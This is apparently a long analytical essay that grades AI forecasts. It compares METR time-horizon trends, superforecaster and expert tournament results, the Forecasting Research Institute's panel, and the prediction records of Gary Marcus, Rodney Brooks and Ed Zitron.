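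The seven-month line most likely fell short because reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links their arrival to faster growth in several measures of ability. In early 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth in horizons at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

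### What the changed task set does to the comparison

The 7-hour projection and the 27-hour measurement come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the projection's error. METR had to change the tasks because the models were becoming too capable for the old set to measure. Even the enlarged set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

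New tasks can shift a model's estimated horizon considerably. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Even if the November tasks had lengthened the best models' horizons by another 55%, the 27 hours would correspond to about 17 hours on the earlier scale, still more than twice the projection. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changed in any re-analysis, but notes that it could still be distorted if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Outsiders cannot test for this bias without more of METR's data.

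The new tasks may also have shortened the measured horizons. Working backward from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 35 minutes in March 2025, but METR had measured about an hour. Either growth was slower at first, or the new tasks give the same model a shorter horizon than the old ones did.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, had this problem with her own forecast. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she revised her guess to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if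 anyone could still measure it. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is close to her first forecast and far below her second. But the second was about the kind of task in the older set, on which METR could no longer tell the strongest models apart, so it is unclear which forecast was better. About a dozen METR staff had also given rough forecasts in an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours, provided METR was still reporting a similar measure.

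Traders have the same difficulty forecasting the speed of growth. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies a question from the 2026 survey, they spread their bets widely, with 53% on a doubling time below four months. That includes 17% on the range from 3.5 to 4 months, which contains METR's November figure. Under the market's terms, a new METR task set counts only if it is a clear successor, with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length. Someone will have to decide whether November's harder tasks qualify before anyone can tell which forecasts were correct.

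## Superforecasters, domain experts and simple extrapolation in one tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared subject experts with superforecasters. Scoring the groups separately shows which one knew more, unlike scoring the median forecast of a whole crowd.

### Four months of argument

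The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who had earned their records mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put them into online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group to argue and revise their forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

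Paying for accuracy works only if someone will eventually know the answer, and many of the questions were about catastrophes as late as 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback comes slowly. For the distant questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted other forecasters' answers and earned more for coming close. If the others are thinking hard, the best guess at their answer is one's own best guess at the truth. But the method also rewards guessing the conventional answer. The organizers added prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

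Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant complained that the organizers had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another reported that people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Answers like these lower the average individual score but have little effect on a group's median.

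### Probabilities for scores that AI reached

The organizers stopped taking forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's count, which apparently treats the parts of a question separately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results.

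| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, multiple-choice questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants spread their probability over a range of possible scores, so any one exact score had almost none. The percentages for the three benchmarks make sense as the probability that a forecast gave to the actual result or anything higher. For example, if a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a score of 80% or more, and the best score turned out to be 80%, the percentage for that forecast would be 10%.

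On this reading, a figure of 50% means that the result matched the forecaster's median. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY therefore indicates a good forecast. The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) ended with "They were all wrong", which is too harsh a description of that forecast.

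The misses are harder to excuse when the four figures are taken together. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster's four figures would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' did, about once in a thousand attempts, and 24.6% or less, as the domain experts' did, about once in 25. The results were not independent, so those odds overstate the case against both groups. But all eight figures are below 50%, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability every time.

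The Olympiad forecast can be scored as a yes-or-no prediction. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95. The experts' is 0.84, about the same as Christiano's 0.85 for his 8% forecast.

The superforecasters also underestimated spending on AI training. Alexander pointed out that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 had probably already cost about $60 million.

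### Equal accuracy overall

Across all the resolved questions, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

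The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

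The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their AI forecasts and hurt their climate forecasts. Their better results on AI may therefore come as much from a general expectation that technology moves fast as from insight into language models.

### Two rules that need no judgment

The institute also tested two mechanical rules. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and the trend rule predicts that it will keep changing as it has been. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

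This result owes much to the choice of questions, so it is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it may appear. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that gives every rare disaster a 0% chance gets a perfect Brier score on those questions until a disaster occurs. A careful person who gives each one a 5% chance scores slightly worse whenever it doesn't happen, but may still be the better forecaster over a century.

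AI was harder for both rules to forecast. The no-change rule would have left MATH at its 2022 score and predicted no Olympiad medal. The trend rule needs past data, and MATH had very little before Minerva's jump in the tournament's first month. Extending that jump, as Steinhardt tried, gave a figure that was much too high. The Olympiad had no trend to extend. The trend rule's overall success is therefore good evidence that trend lines work for slow-moving quantities, but weak evidence that they would have forecast AI progress better than people did.

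### Where base rates fail

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, as Caplan did when he bet against AI passing his exams. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many others suspected recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Their suspicion was sensible, since people had been predicting for decades that humanlike AI was about 30 years away.

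A base rate is useful when the next case comes from the same process as the past ones. Wars and epidemics are frequent enough to count, and their causes change slowly. Carbon capture equipment has to be financed and built, which limits how much its output can change in two years. AI benchmark scores had no similar limit, because developers were multiplying the computing power they used and a single new model could raise the best score overnight. The history of failed AI promises was therefore little help in predicting those scores.

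The scale of a benchmark can also mislead someone who extends past gains. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts on the institute's later panel, acknowledges making this mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%.

The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores gives nearly the same answer. On that curve, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04:

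(0.04 / 0.96) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 2.04

The same gain in ability would raise a model's score from 10% to 18%, from 40% to 58%, or from 90% to 95%. Someone who saw a score rise by two points and expected two more would be far too cautious in the middle of the curve, where MATH and MMLU scores were in mid-2022.

Extrapolating trends works much better for AI capabilities than for their consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters did well by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, but that their record on politics, the economy and culture is worse. Many of their methods either cannot be applied to political change or give the wrong answer when they are.

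### Short-run accuracy and long-run fear

The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

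The resolved questions cannot settle this disagreement. The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. So neither the experts' better forecasts on benchmarks nor the superforecasters' records in other fields support their respective risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%. A real link could still exist, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations toward zero.

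In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

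The next large set of tournament questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, the result would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favor the superforecasters' only slightly.

### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that it plans to run for three years. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can follow how their views change as well as who turns out to be right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute puts the same questions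 to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Narayanan, who had dismissed estimates of extinction risk as pseudo-quantification, co-wrote the white paper. This is consistent with his criticism, since most of the panel's questions concern quantities that will be measurable.

The researchers compared each pair of expert groups' forecasts of AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical than people who work at AI companies. Experts disagreed widely, but their profession did not predict their forecasts.

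The first results were seriously misworded. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance to a slow scenario. Readers found that panelists had to choose among three scenarios, so an answer meant only that a scenario would be the closest match, even if much of it did not come true. More importantly, the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

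A predicted share is different from a probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute asked for predicted shares so that it could reward good answers to a question with no objective result. It corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

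A later question about AGI avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel still decides the outcome, but an answer of 80% means an 80% chance that a majority will agree.

### The panel's first results

Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
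|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: about 4% | 5.7% |
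| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | Experts: 60% by 2040 | OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% right after the survey, matching the experts' median for five years later. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026, and GPT-5.2 got five, a difference of three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they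 had solved three. The gap has since widened, as Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

The time-horizon forecasts show which trend the panel had in mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. Reaching the experts' 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take a doubling time of

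8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

That almost exactly matches METR's original trend of horizons doubling every seven months, although they had been growing faster since 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

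Todd made the same mistake with FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score had passed 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. Part of that rise may come from a new version of the test, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. Faulty answer keys in the old version could have marked correct answers wrong. But the best score had already passed Todd's forecast before these corrections.

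Almost nobody expected AI to progress so fast in mathematics. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, which he had given a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such an achievement was about 2054.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. This supports his 2025 argument that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he also lists his own misses. The timing of the results also favors his conclusion because, as with the bets, forecasts that were too low are proven wrong before forecasts that were too high. The cautious forecasts have held up so far on one subject, the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

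ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or the median member of the public (2033). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to calling the superforecasters "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that many of them thought an early AI win would mean little because the human scores came from one session in 2024, many questions were about weather, sports or financial data, and new systems took the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

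AI came close before any of those dates. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the test, meaning their scores were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Parity falls short of the win the survey asked about, and the objections to the test still apply.

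Superforecasters have changed their views in response to events more than the experts have. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is now 2028, earlier than the experts' median of 2030.

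## Recorded predictions by critics

In March 2022, three months before the tournament opened, Gary Marcus published one of the best-known skeptical predictions about AI in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Marcus and other prominent critics have chosen their own claims and mostly graded them themselves, whereas the tournament's organizers wrote the questions and scored the answers.

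Critics make three kinds of claims: technical claims about what AI systems can do, deployment claims about how much people use them in practice, and financial claims about who will make or lose money. A critic can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a single accuracy percentage for their whole record can mislead.

### The wall

Marcus wrote that the scaling laws Kaplan's team had published two years earlier were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips, arguably had. The laws also described how well a model predicts words, which he thought was a poor measure of comprehension. He wrote that AI "may already be running into scaling limits", citing work at DeepMind and Google in which models larger than GPT-3 were more fluent but gained little on some tests of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

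As a remedy, he proposed a hybrid, often called neurosymbolic AI, that would join neural networks to symbol manipulation, in which a program applies exact rules to explicit symbols, as algebra does. He pointed to a 2021 contest for programs that play NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by a score of 3 to 1.

The essay gave no dates, but most of its claims can be checked against later models. Its title has held up worst. When the essay appeared, the best neural networks failed more than 90% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. By the end of 2026, neural networks had won Olympiad gold medals and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

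The text made a narrower claim, that scale alone would not cure bad reasoning and false statements. Nobody has tested this cleanly, because developers made other improvements while scaling up their models. The closest thing to a test is the Epoch index, on which models without reasoning training improved less than half as fast as the best models with it. Marcus could cite this difference as a sign that scale was not enough. His opponents could reply that the models without reasoning training still improved, so they had not hit a wall.

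False statements have been the most persistent of the faults he listed. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts in a long article, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Both found real errors, but ChatGPT also objected to some correct statements. A year earlier, Luu had found such checks nearly useless. The models had improved a good deal but were still unreliable, which fits this part of the essay.

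Whether the claim about hybrids holds depends on what counts as one. Marcus counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. By that standard, an AI agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes its mistakes is also a hybrid, as is the combination of Claude and Lean behind the Riemann proof. Marcus has said that systems with added reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", according to *Gary Marcus* in the You On AI Field Guide.

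This standard is so broad that the claim is hard to disprove, since Marcus also counted Google Search and ordinary spell checkers. In 2022 he also wanted something more specific. He thought it foolhardy to make a machine relearn what people had already written down in symbols, and he called symbols the best way to handcraft knowledge. Today's agents learned most of what they know from text, and the network itself decides when to use a tool. The AI systems that won at the 2025 Olympiad also wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which suggests that networks can reason at that level without a separate symbolic system. Marcus was right that exact tools would help, but little evidence so far shows that AI needs hand-built knowledge.

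Marcus thinks the essay was right. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". At the end of 2024, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he said that comments from industry insiders appeared to have confirmed his prediction about scaling, and that CNN, The Verge and The Wall Street Journal had taken up the idea of a wall. The insiders' comments are evidence of what people in the industry believed, but the models' scores rose quickly in the following year.

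He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is easier to defend, because AGI has not arrived, but in 2022 he had also suggested that the limits were already close.

### Testing the error lists again

Marcus published a list of absurd answers from GPT-2 in January 2020 and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, a list from GPT-3 that August. In June 2022 Alexander gave many of the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results on Astral Codex Ten.

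| Failures re-tested | Prompts | Correct on the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's, from January 2020 | 9 | 5 to 7, depending on strictness |
| GPT-3's, from August 2020 | 6 | 4.5 |

GPT-2 had answered that one trophy added to two makes five, while the newer model answered three. To get a table through a doorway that was too narrow, the original GPT-3 had suggested sawing the door in half, and the newer model suggested taking the legs off the table. The newer model still answered that a third of a liter would remain in a broken water bottle after all the water came out. It got half a point on a question about a lawyer with stained trousers, where its answer was that he should wear his bathing suit to court but that this would need some explaining.

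Alexander also tried similar prompts to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data by hand, and found no sign that it had. He thought some of the remaining errors came from the wording. For example, GPT-3 described someone from Trenton, New Jersey, as fluent in Spanish. He noted that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, and when he asked directly for the person's likely first language, the model's answer was English.

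Marcus replied that correcting an example does not correct the fault behind it, and that the model would still fail on new cases. Davis pointed out that Alexander had re-tested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not tell whether the new model did worse on others.

Retesting a model only on questions it failed can make it look much better even if it has not changed. Marcus and Davis had tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3. A model with an even chance of answering each one correctly would fail about 75, then get about half of those right on a second try. When Davis ran the whole set on the newer version, he found fewer wild answers, some corrected ones and some that were worse. The gain was far smaller than Alexander's numbers suggest.

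Davis's result weakens Alexander's evidence, though later models improved so much that the general trend is not in doubt. Marcus expected that GPT-4 would still break, though "maybe it will take three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one". But if every model breaks somewhere, one more failure does not show whether the fault is shrinking. If Marcus and Davis had recorded the length of prompt needed to break each new model, both sides would have had a trend to argue over.

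Another of Davis's examples shows how a valid criticism can lead to a poor forecast. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's answers on some tests. Davis got the method to fail on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. The model reasoned in steps and answered nine months. Marcus presented this as another failure of the same kind. Two years later, developers were training models to work in steps, and progress sped up.

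### Twenty-five forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025. He made 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. His record on them varies with the kind of claim.

| Kind | Forecast for 2025 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No AGI | High | Correct |
| Technical | Hallucinations and reasoning errors continue | High | Correct, but with no measure of how many |
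| Technical | Perhaps no leap on every kind of task, but strong models where developers can produce good training data | Low | Close to what happened |
| Deployment | Driverless cars limited to a modest number of cities | High | Correct: Waymo, the US leader, served five |
| Deployment | AI replaces less than 10% of the work force | High | Correct |
| Deployment | AI agents far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly correct, with coding the large exception |
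| Financial | Profits from AI models modest or nonexistent | High | Correct by his count |
| Financial | Valuations of the major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | They had not by the end of the year |

A year later Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, or 94%. If "high confidence" meant 90%, his average Brier score would be about 0.06, which is excellent. But nine of the 17 were predictions that something already true would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the US and unreliable chatbots. The tournament's no-change rule would have done nearly as well. Many of the predictions also lack a threshold. "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI" counts as correct if a model makes a few silly mistakes, even in a year when two companies' models won Olympiad gold.

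Predicting no change still meant disagreeing with other public predictions at the time. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and many companies were promising that AI agents would soon do office work. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. Newport found no equivalent of the successful coding agents for other kinds of work.

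Marcus had low confidence in the most perceptive forecast on the list. He suggested that 2025 might bring models that were very good where developers could generate high-quality training data and only slightly better elsewhere. Litt later described the same unevenness in mathematics, and METR found it when it asked models to design evaluations. Few other forecasts on the list described how models would improve.

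His weakest predictions have been about money. In the same post he admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, let alone one that valued it above $150 billion. He also conceded that he had overstated his forecast of a year of disillusionment for 2024, and that misinformation from AI had so far done less harm than he feared.

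For 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on neurosymbolic methods would increase. He also expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. Finally, he predicted that this list would be less accurate than the previous one, because researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made progress harder to foresee.

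### A data set of 2,218 claims

The largest attempt to grade Marcus's claims was *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, published in March 2026 by a critic, davegoldblatt. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022 and compared them with the evidence as of March 2.

The analysis rated about 68 of the 120 claims about hallucinations (57%) as supported, and about 26 of the 63 claims about a financial bubble (41%) as contradicted. Marcus's claims about specific technical flaws, such as security weaknesses, held up best, while those that deep learning was hitting a wall held up worst. He made the latter more often as the evidence against them grew.

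The main weakness is that language models gave the verdicts and nobody checked them. In a discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt conceded that Claude had recorded no sources or reasoning for its verdicts and called the result closer to a "structured first draft" than a final judgment. ChatGPT's separate check covered 164 broader themes and relied on AI companies' own documents, which are unlikely to confirm a hostile claim about those companies. Agreement between the two models is also weak support because they learned from much of the same text. If Marcus's view of language models is correct, that is another reason to distrust their finding that he is usually right.

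The mix of claims affects the score as much as the judge does. One reader found that the "supported" claims included statements nobody disputes, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Each counts as much as a forecast about the industry. Another reader suggested grading chains of claims together, so that a true statement would earn less credit when Marcus used it to support a false one. That would address his critics' most common complaint, that he argues from undisputed errors to a collapse that has not happened.

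### Brooks and the pace of deployment

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Brooks's predictions use three labels: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. The tables contain 53 entries. Brooks had scored 34 of them by mid-2026, when he published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and the other 19 were still open.

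Of Brooks's 53 entries, 42 say either "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime". Such a prediction fails only if the event happens too soon, and succeeds if it never happens, which suits a forecaster who expects delays. In 2026 Brooks settled seven predictions early. The six "no earlier than" dates held, and the one "by" date failed because no company will be flying tourists to the edge of space every week by the end of 2026.

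Deployment has mostly gone as Brooks expected, or more slowly. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five at the end of 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by industry executives, and none of the 18 whose target dates have passed came true.

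He was less strict with himself about his clearest miss. He had predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He classed it as "hemming and hawing", his category for achievements that seem to meet a prediction but differ from what companies had promised.

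His main reason is that Waymo's cars still depend on people. Remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met about 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some cars blocked intersections. But Brooks's original prediction did not mention remote staff, so a better argument from its wording is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

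Readers in a forum thread titled *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) objected to him grading his own predictions. One thought his standard for driverless cars was so vague that nothing Waymo did could meet it, and another said that a credible scorecard should be on an independent platform such as Metaculus.

The same problem affects his best-known prediction about AI. In 2018 Brooks wrote that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as correct because language models took that role in 2023, though he admits that he did not foresee language models and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of their history makes clear. A strict judge would leave the prediction open until the end of 2027.

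Brooks made five further predictions in 2025, for the decade to 2036. One is that companies will have to surround language models with mechanisms that limit what they can say and do, and will compete mostly over those mechanisms. He cites the rapid improvement of coding assistants as early support. The prediction is close to Marcus's case for hybrids, but their views are not independent. Both men have held leading positions at the robotics company Robust AI, and Marcus cited Brooks in two of his predictions for 2025.

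### Zitron and the collapse

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, has made the boldest financial claims. He argues that generative AI barely improves, loses money and will bring down the companies that depend on it. Luu reviewed his predictions in 2026.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read the posts it linked to. He discarded those he thought ChatGPT had misread, as well as any that were impossible to disprove or bound to come true, and judged the rest himself. This is safer than Goldblatt's method because the language model only located the claims. Luu concluded that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything" that had come due, and that his reasoning was wrong too.

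| Kind | Zitron's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Hallucinations were as rare in 2024 as they would get, so AI could not improve much further | AI improved, partly because coding agents now test their own work |
| Deployment | Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired | 750 million |
| Financial | Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
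| Financial | The coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |

The forum user simianwords has collected others. In 2024, Zitron saw "no signs" that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could do significantly more than it already did. Reasoning models, which use the same design, came out later that year.

Zitron does not state probabilities, but Luu thought some of his wording implied at least 99.9999%. The logarithmic rule deducts 13.8 points for one miss at that level, about as much as for twenty forecasts of 50%. Luu was interpreting angry prose, and Zitron might never have accepted a bet at those odds. But even at 90%, getting nearly every prediction wrong would earn a very poor score.

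Luu is a credible judge because he belongs to neither camp. He does not consider METR's time horizons meaningful, and he had earlier given equally harsh reviews to famous futurists who predicted rapid progress. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it did raise the money. Other critics counted this against him as a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu left it out because almost any company that spends more than it earns must either raise money or collapse.

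That decision makes Luu's audit of Zitron hard to compare with Goldblatt's audit of Marcus. Luu threw out predictions that could hardly fail and Goldblatt kept them, so Marcus's "more right than wrong" result includes many easy claims, while Zitron's near-total failure does not. Applying Luu's rule to Marcus's forecasts for 2025 would remove several of the 16 successes.

Zitron has also made arithmetic errors. He estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that the company's own figures were suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined his spreadsheet and found that it counted the first ten days of March twice, treated two months as one and included a February 30. Once Lee corrected the errors, Anthropic's numbers made sense.

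The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* lists six occasions in two years on which Zitron said that the bubble was about to burst. His reasons changed over that time. The magazine grants that a crash looked plausible in 2024, when models were valuable mainly for what they might do later. Zitron has since written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards. Without a date, his prediction can't be shown to be wrong, and he could claim success if a crash came in any year.

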